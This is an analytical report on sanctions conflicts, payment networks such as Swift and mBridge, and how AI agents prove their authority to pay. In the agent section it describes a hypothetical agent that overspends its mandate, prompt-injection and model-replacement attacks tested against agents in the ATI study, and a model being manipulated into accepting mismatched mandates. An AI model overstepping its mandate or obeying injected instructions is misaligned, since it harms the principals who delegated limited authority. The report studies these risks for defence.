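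About $1.7 billion of the payments were for Cuban parties. The American regulations on Cuba that BNP Paribas admitted conspiring to violate are listed in the annex to the EU's blocking statute, so EU law forbade the bank to obey them. The EU prohibition gave it little protection in New York, where American authorities could enforce the penalty without a European court. But the statute didn't require the bank to hide its customers' names, and the bank could probably have served those customers in euros.

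### Closing a foreign bank's account

Switching to euros avoids the New York check but not the threat of secondary sanctions. Some of the American laws in the EU's annex apply to foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for Iran's central bank or other designated Iranian banks. Penalties can include restrictions or a ban on a bank's correspondent accounts in the United States.

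Suppose a bank in Frankfurt makes a large euro payment for Iran's central bank, entirely through accounts in Europe. American officials can't stop the payment, but they can order banks in New York to close the Frankfurt bank's accounts, which would leave it unable to clear dollars for any of its customers. A bank that wants to keep those accounts will probably check all its payments against the American sanctions list, so the United States gains some influence even over payments in other currencies.

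The Treasury made this threat to the refineries' banks on 28 April 2026, when OFAC warned that foreign financial institutions could face sanctions for facilitating the refineries' transactions, according to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026). China's order came four days later. Fortune (2026) reports that banks can work around the sanctions by settling in yuan, which makes transactions less visible to American authorities. A bank that did this would still risk sanctions if the authorities found out.

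### The case for sanctions and the objections

The United States imposed sanctions on Sudan over the government's support for terrorism and its human rights abuses, including slavery. Later orders cited the conflict in Darfur, where the UN Security Council had recognised serious violations. In the refinery case, the Treasury alleged that Hengli received more than five million barrels of Iranian crude and that part of its purchases earned hundreds of millions of dollars for Iran's military. Hengli denied ever trading with Iran.

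OFAC said China took about 90% of Iran's petroleum exports, so a ban that bound only Americans would have little effect on the trade. Secondary sanctions respond to this problem. American officials also argue that anyone who uses their country's financial system must follow its laws. That argument is strong for payments through New York but weaker for payments that avoid it.

China objects that unilateral sanctions lack authority from the United Nations and interfere with trade that is lawful where it takes place. The Court of Justice referred to the American laws listed in the EU's annex as having been adopted in breach of international law. Companies also complain that they bear the cost of a policy that may soon change. On 22 June 2026, the United States authorised sales of Iranian oil for 60 days after talks with Iran, as Xinhua's *U.S. issues temporary license for Iranian oil sales*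 (2026) reports.

The objectors also make similar claims. The EU has put Chinese companies on its sanctions list over Russia, and CTILS reports that China increasingly forbids anyone anywhere to pass Chinese dual-use goods to parties on China's export control list.

### What software does with opposite orders

The acceptance rule requires a pass from every jurisdiction, so any one state can block a transaction by prohibiting it. A payment gets the same pass whether a state permits it or requires it, so the rule cannot represent a duty to pay.

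| One state | Another state | Result under the rule | Law broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Permits | Refuse | None |
| Forbids | Requires | Refuse | The second state's |
| Permits | Requires | Pay, if every check passes in time | None, unless an error or delay stops the payment |

False alarms are more serious in the case shown in the last row. A filter that wrongly stops a permitted payment causes inconvenience, but if the law requires the payment, stopping it may be a breach.

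When states disagree about which of them a transaction concerns, the person who configures the software decides. Loading the American list lets the United States block a euro payment between Germany and Korea, and leaving it out may expose the bank to American penalties. The bank will usually load the list, because loading it risks one customer's business, while leaving it out might risk the bank's dollar accounts.

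Programmers could add a third result, "must pay". The software could then detect that one state forbids a payment and another requires it, but no outcome would be lawful in both states.

The EU's blocking statute is even harder to encode because it depends on the reason for a refusal. Telekom could end its contracts without giving a reason, but screening software usually records why it stopped a payment. An entry that shows only a match with the American list could be the evidence that shifts the burden of proof to the bank. Deleting the entry would be a bad solution because supervisors also need it to check the bank's work.

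### Licences and exemptions

Either state can end the conflict by relaxing its order. If the state that forbids the payment grants a licence, its O_j(x) changes from {refuse} to {pay, refuse}. If the state that requires the payment grants an exemption, its O_j(x) changes from {pay} to {pay, refuse}. In both cases, the company again has an outcome that breaks no law.

Software can check licences fairly well. Project Mandala's prototype searched for a central bank's approval before allowing a loan above the limit. A system that checks licences would need each licence's scope and expiry date, since a payment made under a 60-day licence may be lawful on the 60th day and illegal on the 61st. It would also have to distinguish a licence to trade in Iranian oil from permission to deal with a particular refinery.

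Getting permission is the harder part. According to Fortune, an applicant for a Chinese exemption may have to show exceptional hardship or inconvenience. It must also tell the ministry that it wants to follow foreign sanctions the ministry has just condemned, and a company with a large business in China may be reluctant to do that.

### Comity and narrower claims

Under comity, courts consider another state's laws and interests out of respect, without a strict duty to do so. Comity offers little help if one state merely permits what another forbids. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court let an American competition case proceed against London reinsurers whose conduct British law allowed. The Court saw no real conflict because the reinsurers could have obeyed both laws.

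On that reasoning, a blocking law strengthens a company's case by making it impossible to obey both states. But the same court had held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a French blocking law did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. Blocking laws also leave little room for comity. The EU refuses to recognise certain foreign decisions, and China lets the losing party recover its losses from the winner.

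The proportionality test in Bank Melli comes closer to a compromise. A German court has to consider what the American sanctions could cost Telekom, even though it doesn't have to respect them. This protects the company without the court accepting that the United States had a right to impose them. But a court applies the test after the contract has ended, and the outcome would be hard to predict with software.

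States could prevent many of these disputes by claiming less jurisdiction. If the United States applied its sanctions only to Americans and to dealings on its territory, the euro payment in Frankfurt would cause no conflict. China's refinery order is fairly narrow, since it names five companies and one set of American measures.

Recently, states have mostly been making broader claims over foreign trade. A US law signed in September 2026 allows tariffs of up to 100% on countries that import Russian oil or gas, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). In November, the United States imposed what were reportedly its first Cuba-related sanctions on Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms*, 2026). States that can influence trade abroad are unlikely to give up that power to simplify payment software.

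### Referring the payment to a person

A person can apply for a licence or exemption, ask whether a state's claim is valid, or propose another currency. If none of these works, someone has to decide which law to break and prepare to defend the choice. A company's managers should make that decision, since it may determine which country the company can keep operating in.

Referral may take longer than a payment system allows. MOFCOM can take 30 days to decide on an exemption, while Nexus aims to deliver most payments within 60 seconds. Holding the payment in the meantime leaves the recipient unpaid, and the state that requires payment may treat the delay as a refusal. If the money has already reached New York, the bank there may have to freeze it before anyone in Germany can respond.

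It is therefore better to look for conflicts before the retailer signs a contract, when it could still choose another supplier without breaking one. But if its only reason for rejecting the first supplier was an American law listed in the annex to the EU's blocking statute, even that choice would breach the statute.

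## Who controls the network that states share

A retailer can change supplier to avoid a sanctions conflict, but its bank still needs a network to pay the new supplier. Each state may check the payment under its own law, yet the checks depend on a system the banks share, such as Swift messaging, Agorá's unifying ledger or the Nexus hub. Even eIDAS has a shared part, because software finds each country's list of trusted issuers through a central list that the European Commission signs.

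Control over the shared network can mean seeing the traffic, changing the rules or cutting off a member. Cutting off a bank is much blunter than rejecting one of its payments, because it also stops payments that every state concerned permits.

### How Iranian and Russian banks lost access to Swift

Swift is a Belgian cooperative owned by the financial institutions that use it. The National Bank of Belgium leads the central banks that oversee it. Swift holds no money, so a disconnected bank keeps its accounts abroad and can still send instructions by other methods. But those methods are slower and less secure, and many correspondent banks won't accept them.

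On 15 March 2012, EU governments decided to bar messaging companies from serving Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. As a Belgian company, Swift had to obey, and it disconnected the banks two days later. The EU wrote the ban into directly binding law that month in Regulation 267/2012. It was also under outside pressure, as the US Senate was considering a bill that threatened Swift with sanctions. After the EU lifted the ban in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, Swift reconnected most of the banks.

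In November 2018, Swift suspended several Iranian banks again, this time without any EU ban. By then the United States had restored its secondary sanctions, which under a 2012 law could extend to companies that provided messaging to certain Iranian banks. The EU's blocking statute covered that law, so Swift could not lawfully give it as a reason. Swift said it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

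In 2022, the EU legally required Swift to disconnect several Russian banks. Regulation 2022/345 named seven and set a deadline of 12 March. The EU added three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. It left Gazprombank connected at the time because European companies used it to pay for Russian gas.

The EU has the clearest legal power over Swift because the company is in Belgium. But the suspension in 2018 suggests that the United States can get much the same result by threatening sanctions, even when that result conflicts with EU law.

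### American access to Swift's data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began obtaining Swift's records to trace terrorist financing. It used administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval. Swift kept a copy of its worldwide traffic at a data centre in Virginia, so the subpoenas could cover even messages between two European banks. *The New York Times* and other newspapers disclosed the programme in June 2006.

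Swift then reorganised its data centres, and from the end of 2009 it no longer stored messages between European banks in the United States. The Treasury now needed the EU's help. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010, but a revised one took effect that August. It works like this:

1. The Treasury asks Swift for categories of messages and sends a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency.
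2. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible and leaves out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area.
3. If Europol approves, Swift has to hand over the data.
4. Treasury analysts may search it only if they already have information linking the subject of the search to terrorism. Overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block a search.
5. The Treasury deletes data that no search has extracted within five years.

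Europol approves large sets of messages rather than individual searches, which makes its check fairly weak. When its data protection supervisors first inspected the arrangement, they found that the written requests were too general for Europol to judge, but Europol had approved them all. In 2013, after reports that American intelligence had tapped Swift directly, the European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the Commission kept it in force.

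### The theory of weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains both uses of Swift with one theory. Networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining the hub that already has the most members. A state can exploit a hub by learning about other countries' dealings from its traffic (the "panopticon effect") or by denying others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs legal power over the hub and domestic agencies able to use that power.

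The theory fits Swift well, but Farrell and Newman built it partly on Swift, so the fit is weaker evidence than a fit with a network they had not studied. Marieke de Goede and Carola Westermeier, in *Infrastructural Geopolitics* (2022), object to treating financial networks as ready-made instruments of state power. What a state can do with a network also depends on how engineers and companies have built it. For instance, the Treasury could read European messages because Swift had chosen to keep a copy in Virginia.

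Another objection is that oil is harder to exploit in this way than finance, as Emily Meierding argues in a 2021 collection that Farrell and Newman edited with Daniel Drezner. It is also hard to tell how much a cut-off achieves. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, three years after losing access to Swift, but other sanctions had deprived it of much of its oil income in the same period.

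Farrell and Newman expected that states would look for ways around a hub they feared. China launched its own interbank payment system, CIPS, in 2015. mBridge goes further because it changes how banks settle payments as well as how they send messages.

### How mBridge settles without dollars

mBridge is a shared ledger on which banks pay one another in central bank digital currencies, which are digital forms of the money that central banks issue. The BIS began the project in 2021 with the central banks of China, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Hong Kong's monetary authority. According to BIS's *Project mBridge reached minimum viable product stage* (2024), the partners tested it with real money in 2022, and the Saudi central bank joined in 2024.

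Suppose the furniture shop in Thailand owes a factory in China 200,000 yuan. The shop's bank exchanges digital baht for digital yuan with another bank on the ledger. A smart contract links the two transfers, as on Agorá. The shop's bank then sends the yuan directly to the factory's bank.

The payment avoids New York, as a euro payment would, but the banks in Thailand and China still have to apply their own countries' laws.

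### Why the BIS left

In October 2024, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, described the technology behind mBridge as a way around sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *BIS Steps Back From Digital Payment Project Touted by Putin* (2024) reports that the BIS announced soon afterwards that it was leaving the project. The BIS's general manager, Agustín Carstens, denied that politics was the reason and said the partners could continue alone after four years of joint work. But Carstens also said the platform was "not mature enough to start operating" and needed many more years, according to Reuters journalist Graham. Carstens said the BIS's products must not help anyone violate sanctions.

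Ma (2026) writes in *China suffers another setback in effort to de-dollarize global finance* that the United States had reportedly lobbied the BIS to leave. The timing makes political pressure plausible but doesn't prove it.

Saudi Arabia's departure is similarly unclear. Its central bank finished a proof of concept on 13 May 2025 and stopped participating, though this became widely known only in September 2026. الاقتصادية's *المركزي السعودي* (2026) reports that, according to the central bank, its role was limited from the start and ended as planned. A source told the *Financial Times* that the bank no longer wanted to be publicly connected with mBridge. Macau has since joined, so the members are now mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Thailand and the UAE.

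### How much money moves over mBridge

In June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that preparations for a commercial launch were well advanced, though no date was known, and that fees would be about half those of standard systems (PYMNTS, *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System*, 2026). Banks were already selling the service, so "launch" is slightly misleading. An unnamed employee of a large Chinese state bank told 上海证券报 that the fastest payments took seven seconds and that costs had fallen by more than half (*数字人民币借“桥”出海提速*, 2026). Neither figure is an average from an independent study.

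Published volumes disagree:

| Period | Cumulative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2025 | Almost 500 billion yuan ($74.4 billion) | China's central bank |
| Reported in January 2026 | $55.5 billion, in more than 4,000 payments | Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank |
| To late June 2026 | 600 billion yuan ($88.6 billion) | A press report on the whole platform |
| To the end of June 2026 | More than 600 billion yuan | A press report on Bank of China alone |

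The first two figures come from China Daily's *Digital yuan use gathering pace* (2026) and The Standard's *China led cross border digital currency platform sees surge*. The June figures come from Wu's *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform’s largest transfers yet* (2026) and 朱's *突破6000亿元！中国银行接连落地多笔百亿级“货币桥”跨境交易* (2026). If Bank of China alone had passed 600 billion yuan, the platform's total was probably well above that.

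The central bank's figure covers several years but equals only about 0.04% of all cross-border payments in 2024. The Atlantic Council's numbers imply an average payment of almost $14 million, so mBridge has mostly been used for large transfers.

Banks trading on China's interbank currency market were first able to settle over mBridge on 30 November 2026. Ten did so that day, for about 43 million yuan in total, according to 金融界's *工商银行、中国银行等10家银行首批落地外汇交易直通货币桥结算 首日规模约4300万元* (2026). All ten were mainland Chinese banks or their operations in Hong Kong and Macau, and none of the trades involved baht or dirhams.

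### Who could stop a payment on mBridge

Each of the four founding authorities set up a validating node, a computer that helps confirm changes to the ledger. A steering committee wrote the rulebook. Each country's central bank decides which of its commercial banks may join, and 49 banks had joined by mid-2026, including 21 foreign banks. 第一财经's *穆长春：央行数字货币重塑跨境支付* (2026) adds that members can store and manage their data locally.

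These arrangements spread power unevenly. China supplied the key technology, and the Chinese central bank's digital currency institute operates the platform, according to 财经's *穆长春：2025年底货币桥累计交易近5000亿元* (2026). The institute's head, Mu Changchun, says the ultimate goal is multilateral governance on equal terms.

The number of nodes needed to confirm a payment matters as well. Many shared ledgers require more than two thirds of their validators to agree. With n validators, the smallest sufficient number q and the smallest number b that can block a payment are:

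q = the smallest whole number greater than 2n/3

b = n − q + 1

With four validators, q is 3 and b is 2. If mBridge used this rule, the authorities of mainland China and Hong Kong could together block any payment, and so could those of Thailand and the UAE. If Macau ran a fifth validator, q would be 4, and the three Chinese authorities could block a payment but could not confirm one without Thailand or the UAE.

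The digital yuan gives China a further advantage that voting rules don't remove. By November 2025, it accounted for more than 95% of the value on mBridge. If China's central bank stopped a foreign bank from using the digital yuan, that bank could do little on the platform, even if it remained a member.

### Less dependence, or separate blocs

A second network reduces dependence only for the payments that can move to it. A Thai bank could pay a Chinese factory over mBridge after losing access to Swift, but it couldn't pay a German supplier that way. It might also keep screening its mBridge payments against the American list to protect its dollar accounts. Alisha Chhangani of the Atlantic Council expects mBridge to erode the dollar's dominance gradually, if at all, rather than challenge it directly, which seems right at present volumes.

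Rival networks could also fragment verification. If the banks on one network apply American sanctions and those on another do not, the second may accept a payment that the first rejects. An attestation from one network may be unusable on the other because the other's software can't read it or its members don't trust the authority behind it. Miao Yanliang, chief economist at a Chinese investment bank, told China Daily that the main challenge for the digital yuan is connecting systems with different technical standards and compliance rules.

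States can reinforce the division by penalising the use of a rival network. Russia has its own messaging system, SPFS. In June 2024 the EU banned European companies outside Russia from connecting to it, and that November the American sanctions office warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions.

So far, though, the networks' memberships overlap a good deal. Thailand belongs to mBridge and Nexus, and Xinhua's *Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand to develop common approaches for cross-border digital money* (2026) reports that it has also joined BLOOM, a Singaporean initiative on digital money. The British bank Standard Chartered uses Swift, and its Chinese subsidiary is one of 26 institutions that signed up in June for CBETS, a separate digital yuan platform (Xinhua's *26 financial institutions sign on as direct participants with e-CNY Center International* (2026)). Separate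 blocs could still form, but for now the networks seem to be competing for the same countries.

### What smaller states gain and lose

For a small country that has lost correspondent banks, another network may be the only affordable way to pay some trading partners. It also gives the country some bargaining power, because it could leave a hub that raises its fees or makes political demands.

But each extra network a state joins brings its own software, rulebook and supervision to pay for, and a small central bank has few staff to send to the committees that set the rules. Joining can also strain relations with a larger state, whether or not that happened with Saudi Arabia.

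The UAE's central bank runs its own settlement platform, Jisr, which Commercial Bank of Dubai and Bank of China have used to exchange transfers in digital dirhams (الإمارات اليوم, *«دبي التجاري» يُنفّذ تحويلات بالدرهم الرقمي*, 2026). Azerbaijan's central bank joined on 30 November (kiffmeister, *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261201)*, 2026). This makes the UAE less dependent on China's platform and gives Azerbaijan a new payment route, though one that depends on the UAE.

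### Designs that limit control

| Design choice | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National ledgers, as in Agorá | Each central bank's control of its own money | Who runs the part that connects them |
| Open standards | The ability to switch networks cheaply | Whether another network will accept the member |
| Shared ownership, as with Nexus | A vote on rules and fees | The home country's power over the operator |
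| Exit rights | The ability to leave with money and records | Whether trading partners leave too |

Shared ownership is probably the easiest safeguard to overrate. Swift's users own it, but they didn't vote on whether to disconnect the Russian banks, because EU law required it. Moving the headquarters to a neutral country would change which government can give such orders, but the operator would still have to obey some government's law.

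Members could instead divide the operator's powers among several countries. If Thailand and the UAE each ran a node with software they had inspected, China could not secretly change the ledger's rules for them. Both countries would need engineers who could review each update, and the right to refuse an update without losing access. Requiring every member's consent would protect the smallest members but would also let any member block an urgent security fix.

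Rules on excluding a country can help where no law compels the exclusion. The rulebook could require a stated reason, advance notice and a vote in which that country's rivals don't have a majority. It could also let payments finish if they have already passed their checks.

Exit rights need similar detail. If Thailand left mBridge, foreign banks might still hold digital baht, and the Thai central bank would have to exchange it for ordinary money. Thai banks holding digital yuan would need China to promise the same. They would also need copies of their transaction records in a format other systems can read, since a supervisor or court might ask about a payment years later.

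## How an AI agent proves whom it acts for

A bank has to know which customer ordered a payment, whichever network carries it. If an AI agent placed the order, the bank also has to know whether the customer authorized the agent to do so. Financial officials in two distant parts of the world raised this problem on the same day in November, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). The problem is harder for a checker abroad, who has usually never dealt with the agent or the company that runs it.

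Such a checker needs four facts:

- **The principal.** Sanctions lists contain people and firms, so the name of a program is of little use.
- **The limits of the agent's authority**, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted suppliers.
- **Whether the authority is still valid.** The principal may have withdrawn it an hour ago.
- **Which software is acting.** An agent can behave very differently if someone changes its model or its instructions.

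Many agents log in as their user, so the other side sees an ordinary customer and can't tell that an agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, calls this impersonation. It recommends delegation instead, where the agent's credential names both the user and the agent. Existing login standards can handle delegation fairly well inside one company, but the paper finds large gaps when an agent deals with another organisation or hands work to another agent.

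### One request through a chain of agents

Suppose the German furniture retailer has bought wardrobes in Malaysia and lets a purchasing agent arrange the transport. The purchasing agent gives the job to a freight agent run by another company. A Malaysian shipping line then receives a booking from software it has never heard of. A signed chain of mandates would let it check the booking:

1. The retailer signs a mandate allowing the purchasing agent, identified by its public key, to spend up to $20,000 on transport until 31 January.
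2. The purchasing agent signs a narrower mandate for the freight agent's public key. It covers one container from Port Klang to Hamburg, for up to $6,000, until Friday.
3. The freight agent signs a booking for $5,400 and attaches both mandates.
4. The shipping line verifies the retailer's signature. It then checks that the purchasing agent's key signed the second mandate and the freight agent's key signed the booking.
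5. It confirms that the second mandate grants nothing the first did not, that the booking is within both, and that both are still valid.

If A_i is the set of actions that mandate i allows, the rule for a request r at the end of n mandates is:

Accept r only if r ∈ A_n and A_n ⊆ A_(n−1) ⊆ … ⊆ A_1.

A booking for $6,500 would fail, even though the retailer's own limit is $20,000.

The rule limits each request but not the total. The purchasing agent could give ten freight agents a $6,000 mandate each, and all ten bookings would pass even if they totaled $60,000. Somebody has to keep a running total, which is difficult if the bookings go to ten different shipping lines. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies limiting combined actions and enforcing permissions at the moment an agent acts as the two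 main unresolved gaps. The review found few documented systems in which users can reliably trace an agent's actions, limit them and contest them afterwards.

Withdrawing authority is also difficult. In one method, the purchasing agent asks a central server for each narrower credential. This adds a delay, but the server can refuse once the retailer has withdrawn its authority. In the other, the agent creates the narrower credential itself, without contacting anyone. That suits agents from different companies, but the shipping line may never learn of the retailer's withdrawal. South calls revocation largely unsolved and suggests limiting how often an agent can use a credential. If the freight agent's mandate covers only one booking, a late withdrawal leaves the retailer with at most one unwanted container booking.

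Agents can also copy themselves, and a copy may no longer exist when an investigator asks what it did. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the task of tying every action to a human principal "thin" identity. It proposes a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. An action would count as the company's only if it came with the company's digital certificate. This would give the shipping line somebody to sue, but Malaysia would first have to recognise such a company.

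### Mandates for shopping agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) implements part of this for online purchases. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific goods, and the payment mandate shows the card network and other firms handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

A user who is present approves the exact purchase and signs both mandates. A user who wants the agent to shop alone signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price. After the agent chooses a product, the merchant signs the final order, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that order. The merchant and the payment firms must then use ordinary code to compare the closed mandates with the open ones, because a language model could be manipulated into accepting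 mandates that don't match. The screen on which the user signs must not depend on a language model either.

After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it receives a signed rejection. Otherwise it could spend the same €600 at two shops. But a shop can't tell by itself whether the agent has broken this rule. The firm that supplies the payment credential is probably best placed to notice, since both payments need its approval.

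AP2 covers the limits of an agent's authority better than the other three facts. It recommends short expiry dates for open mandates. It proves that the agent holds a particular key but, as Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* points out, not who the agent is. It shows each recipient only the limits relevant to the order. This protects the user's privacy, but a bank screening for sanctions will still need the principal's name from the account. Version 0.2 excludes delegation between agents, so it couldn't support the freight booking.

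In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and Mastercard contributed a compatible framework called Verifiable Intent. The Alliance is using both as a starting point for common standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Europe's identity wallets might supply the link to the principal. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and a European project called WE BUILD favour this.

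### Know-your-agent schemes

Banks must already know their customers. Zhuoqun Bian of the Chinese company Ant Digital Technologies argues that they now also need to know their customers' agents, including whom each agent belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*).

The payment companies began with separate systems. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Ant International's Agentic Mobile Protocol. On 10 September, the three said they would work on a common framework. According to Reuters, they would recognise trusted agents from one another's systems but keep their own approval and risk checks. A Mastercard merchant might therefore accept Visa's identification of an agent and still refuse the sale, much as Thai customs can accept that a certificate is genuine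 and refuse the lower tariff.

Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are limiting their work on an agent identity standard to payment systems in Singapore, where the central bank convenes the platform they are using, according to their press release on Business Wire. Vaughn, in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, notes that the announcement gave no specifications, governance or timeline. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for comment. The framework would let the firms handling a card payment see what the consumer authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

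*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots, one of which handles live payments. In that pilot, an agent starts the payment of an approved invoice, the billing company Billtrust authenticates the agent using Visa's protocol, and another company, BILL, completes the payment.

The other pilot is closer to a cross-border check. An agent of the Korean company Hyundai Card managed euros in a Frankfurt account at Kinexys, the blockchain unit of the American bank J.P. Morgan, and could request currency trades. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. An agent on the bank's side could then make the trade, refuse it or refer it to a person.

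Daly gives no error rates for either pilot. Both involved companies that had already agreed to work together, so the pilots are fairly good evidence that the software can check a mandate, but weak evidence about how it handles agents from strangers. Recognising agents could, however, reduce false alarms. Fraud filters tend to flag a purchase made at three in the morning from a cloud server, which is normal for an agent.

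### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a design in which no organisation has to accept a common authority. Each organisation keeps its own rules and log and runs its own certificate authority, which certifies only that organisation's agents. Before their agents deal with each other, two organisations exchange only the public keys of their certificate authorities. This is per-jurisdiction verification, except that each jurisdiction is an organisation rather than a state.

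In one example, an agent at one university asks another university to mark a student as graduated. The second university checks the agent's signature, then its certificate, and confirms that its own agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions. All these checks pass, but the second university's rules let outsiders read its records but not change them, so it refuses when its agent tries to save the change. It logs every action it allows, and each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes later editing.

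Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks on five AI models, mostly with 75 trials per attack. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without the checks to 84% with them. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request.

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
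| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| One organisation orders a change to another's records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |

If an agent's model is replaced but its key and certificate stay the same, every other check still passes. This is the best argument for checking which software is acting.

The tests cover separate organisations less fully than the design does. All the simulated organisations ran in one program and shared one log. When a request passed between organisations, the receiving organisation checked at entry only whether it had revoked the sender, and did not verify the certificate again. The simulation had no delegation mandates because a single monitor could see every step. The models were also small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current models would probably give different results where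 the outcome depends on the model refusing.

Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package that also lets the receiving organisation check the calling agent's model, tools and instructions. The package relies on a report from the computer the agent runs on, so a dishonest operator could send a false report.

### China's split between identity and agent

Most of these schemes make the agent or its principal easier to identify. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that proves a principal exists without telling businesses who it is. Two government bodies each hold half of the link:

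| Body | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number 8841 belongs to a particular person | Which agents that person has |
| State Information Center | Reference number 8841 belongs to a particular agent's key | Who the person is |

A person proves their identity to the ministry once, including with a face scan, and can then link any number of agents to that identity. For a company, the national business register takes the ministry's place. When an agent calls a service that requires proof, it presents a credential showing that it has a verified principal, and the service keeps a record of that proof. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority can order the State Information Center to reveal the reference number and then order the ministry to reveal the name.

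Neither body can identify the principal alone, so a thief who copies one database gets only half of the link. But both belong to the same state, and no technical measure stops an authority that can compel both from joining the halves. He and his colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody can audit a whole trace, because an auditor who combined the two logs would hold both halves. Someone who wants to avoid responsibility could pay another person to register. Agents that share a connector also use the same key, so nobody can tell from the records which of them acted.

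The paper dates from July, before a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no operating results. Its authors work for the organisations behind the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the joint venture that runs it.

An identity from this system has no standing under eIDAS, because the credential depends on Chinese institutions and on Chinese procedures for revealing a name, and Europe has no agreement to recognise either. According to He and colleagues, no mutual recognition agreement for agent identities exists elsewhere either. A European wallet lets its holder decide what to disclose, while the Chinese system hides the name from every business and lets the state recover it. If an anonymous Chinese agent defrauded a German shop, the shop would need help from the Chinese authorities to find out whom to sue. A bank in New York can't check an unnamed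 principal against a sanctions list, so it would still depend on the name that the customer's own bank supplies.

He and colleagues predict that recognition will break down where legal protections differ. In their example, courts in one state effectively control official requests for a name, while courts in another don't. They argue that the first state must not tell the second whom its agents act for without the protections it requires at home. The market for agents would then divide between states with such protections and states without them.

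Part of this is advice that states may not follow. Trade gives them a reason to compromise, and they could recognise foreign credentials for small purchases while refusing to reveal names. The prediction is more convincing for large payments, where a credential is much less useful if nobody can trace the person behind it. The agreements that states sign over the next few years will test the prediction.

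### Whose act it is in law

Even a perfect record of what an agent did doesn't establish whether the act legally counts as its user's. Suppose a consumer gives an agent a bank login and tells it to spend no more than 600 dollars or euros on a desk, but the agent pays 900.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. If a consumer gives an agent their login and the agent makes a payment that exceeds its instructions, the payment still counts as authorised unless the consumer had already told the bank that the agent's authority was over, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* by the law firm Goodwin. Goodwin considers this largely settled between customers and banks, but the regulation refers to a "person" who received the credentials, so a court may have to decide whether that means the software or the company running it.

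Other American payments follow different rules. A credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. For business payment orders and wire transfers, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by an order even if nobody authorised it.

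In the EU, the same desk payment may not count as authorised. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If the consumer denies consenting, the bank's record that somebody used the login correctly is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The consumer never agreed to pay 900, but may still have to bear the loss if handing over the login was grossly negligent.

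European law can also cause problems when the agent follows the user's instructions. Online payments normally need strong customer authentication, which combines two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone. The resulting code must be specific to the amount and the recipient. If the agent finds a desk for €550 under a mandate for "up to €600 from any furniture shop", the mandate contains neither the final amount nor the recipient. AP2's method for users who are present fits this requirement much better than its method for agents shopping alone. Some payments are exempt, for instance small ones and those to trusted recipients, but the exemptions don't obviously cover a €550 purchase from a new shop.

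UNCITRAL's 2024 model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing it. The law concerns the customer's contract with the shop but doesn't cover a dispute with the bank.

| Rule | Question it answers | Result for the payment of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Can the consumer recover the money from the bank? | Probably not, because the payment counts as authorised |
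| EU payment law | Can the consumer recover the money from the bank? | Doubtful, because the consumer consented only to 600 |
| UNCITRAL model law, where a state has enacted it | Is the consumer bound by the purchase? | Normally yes |

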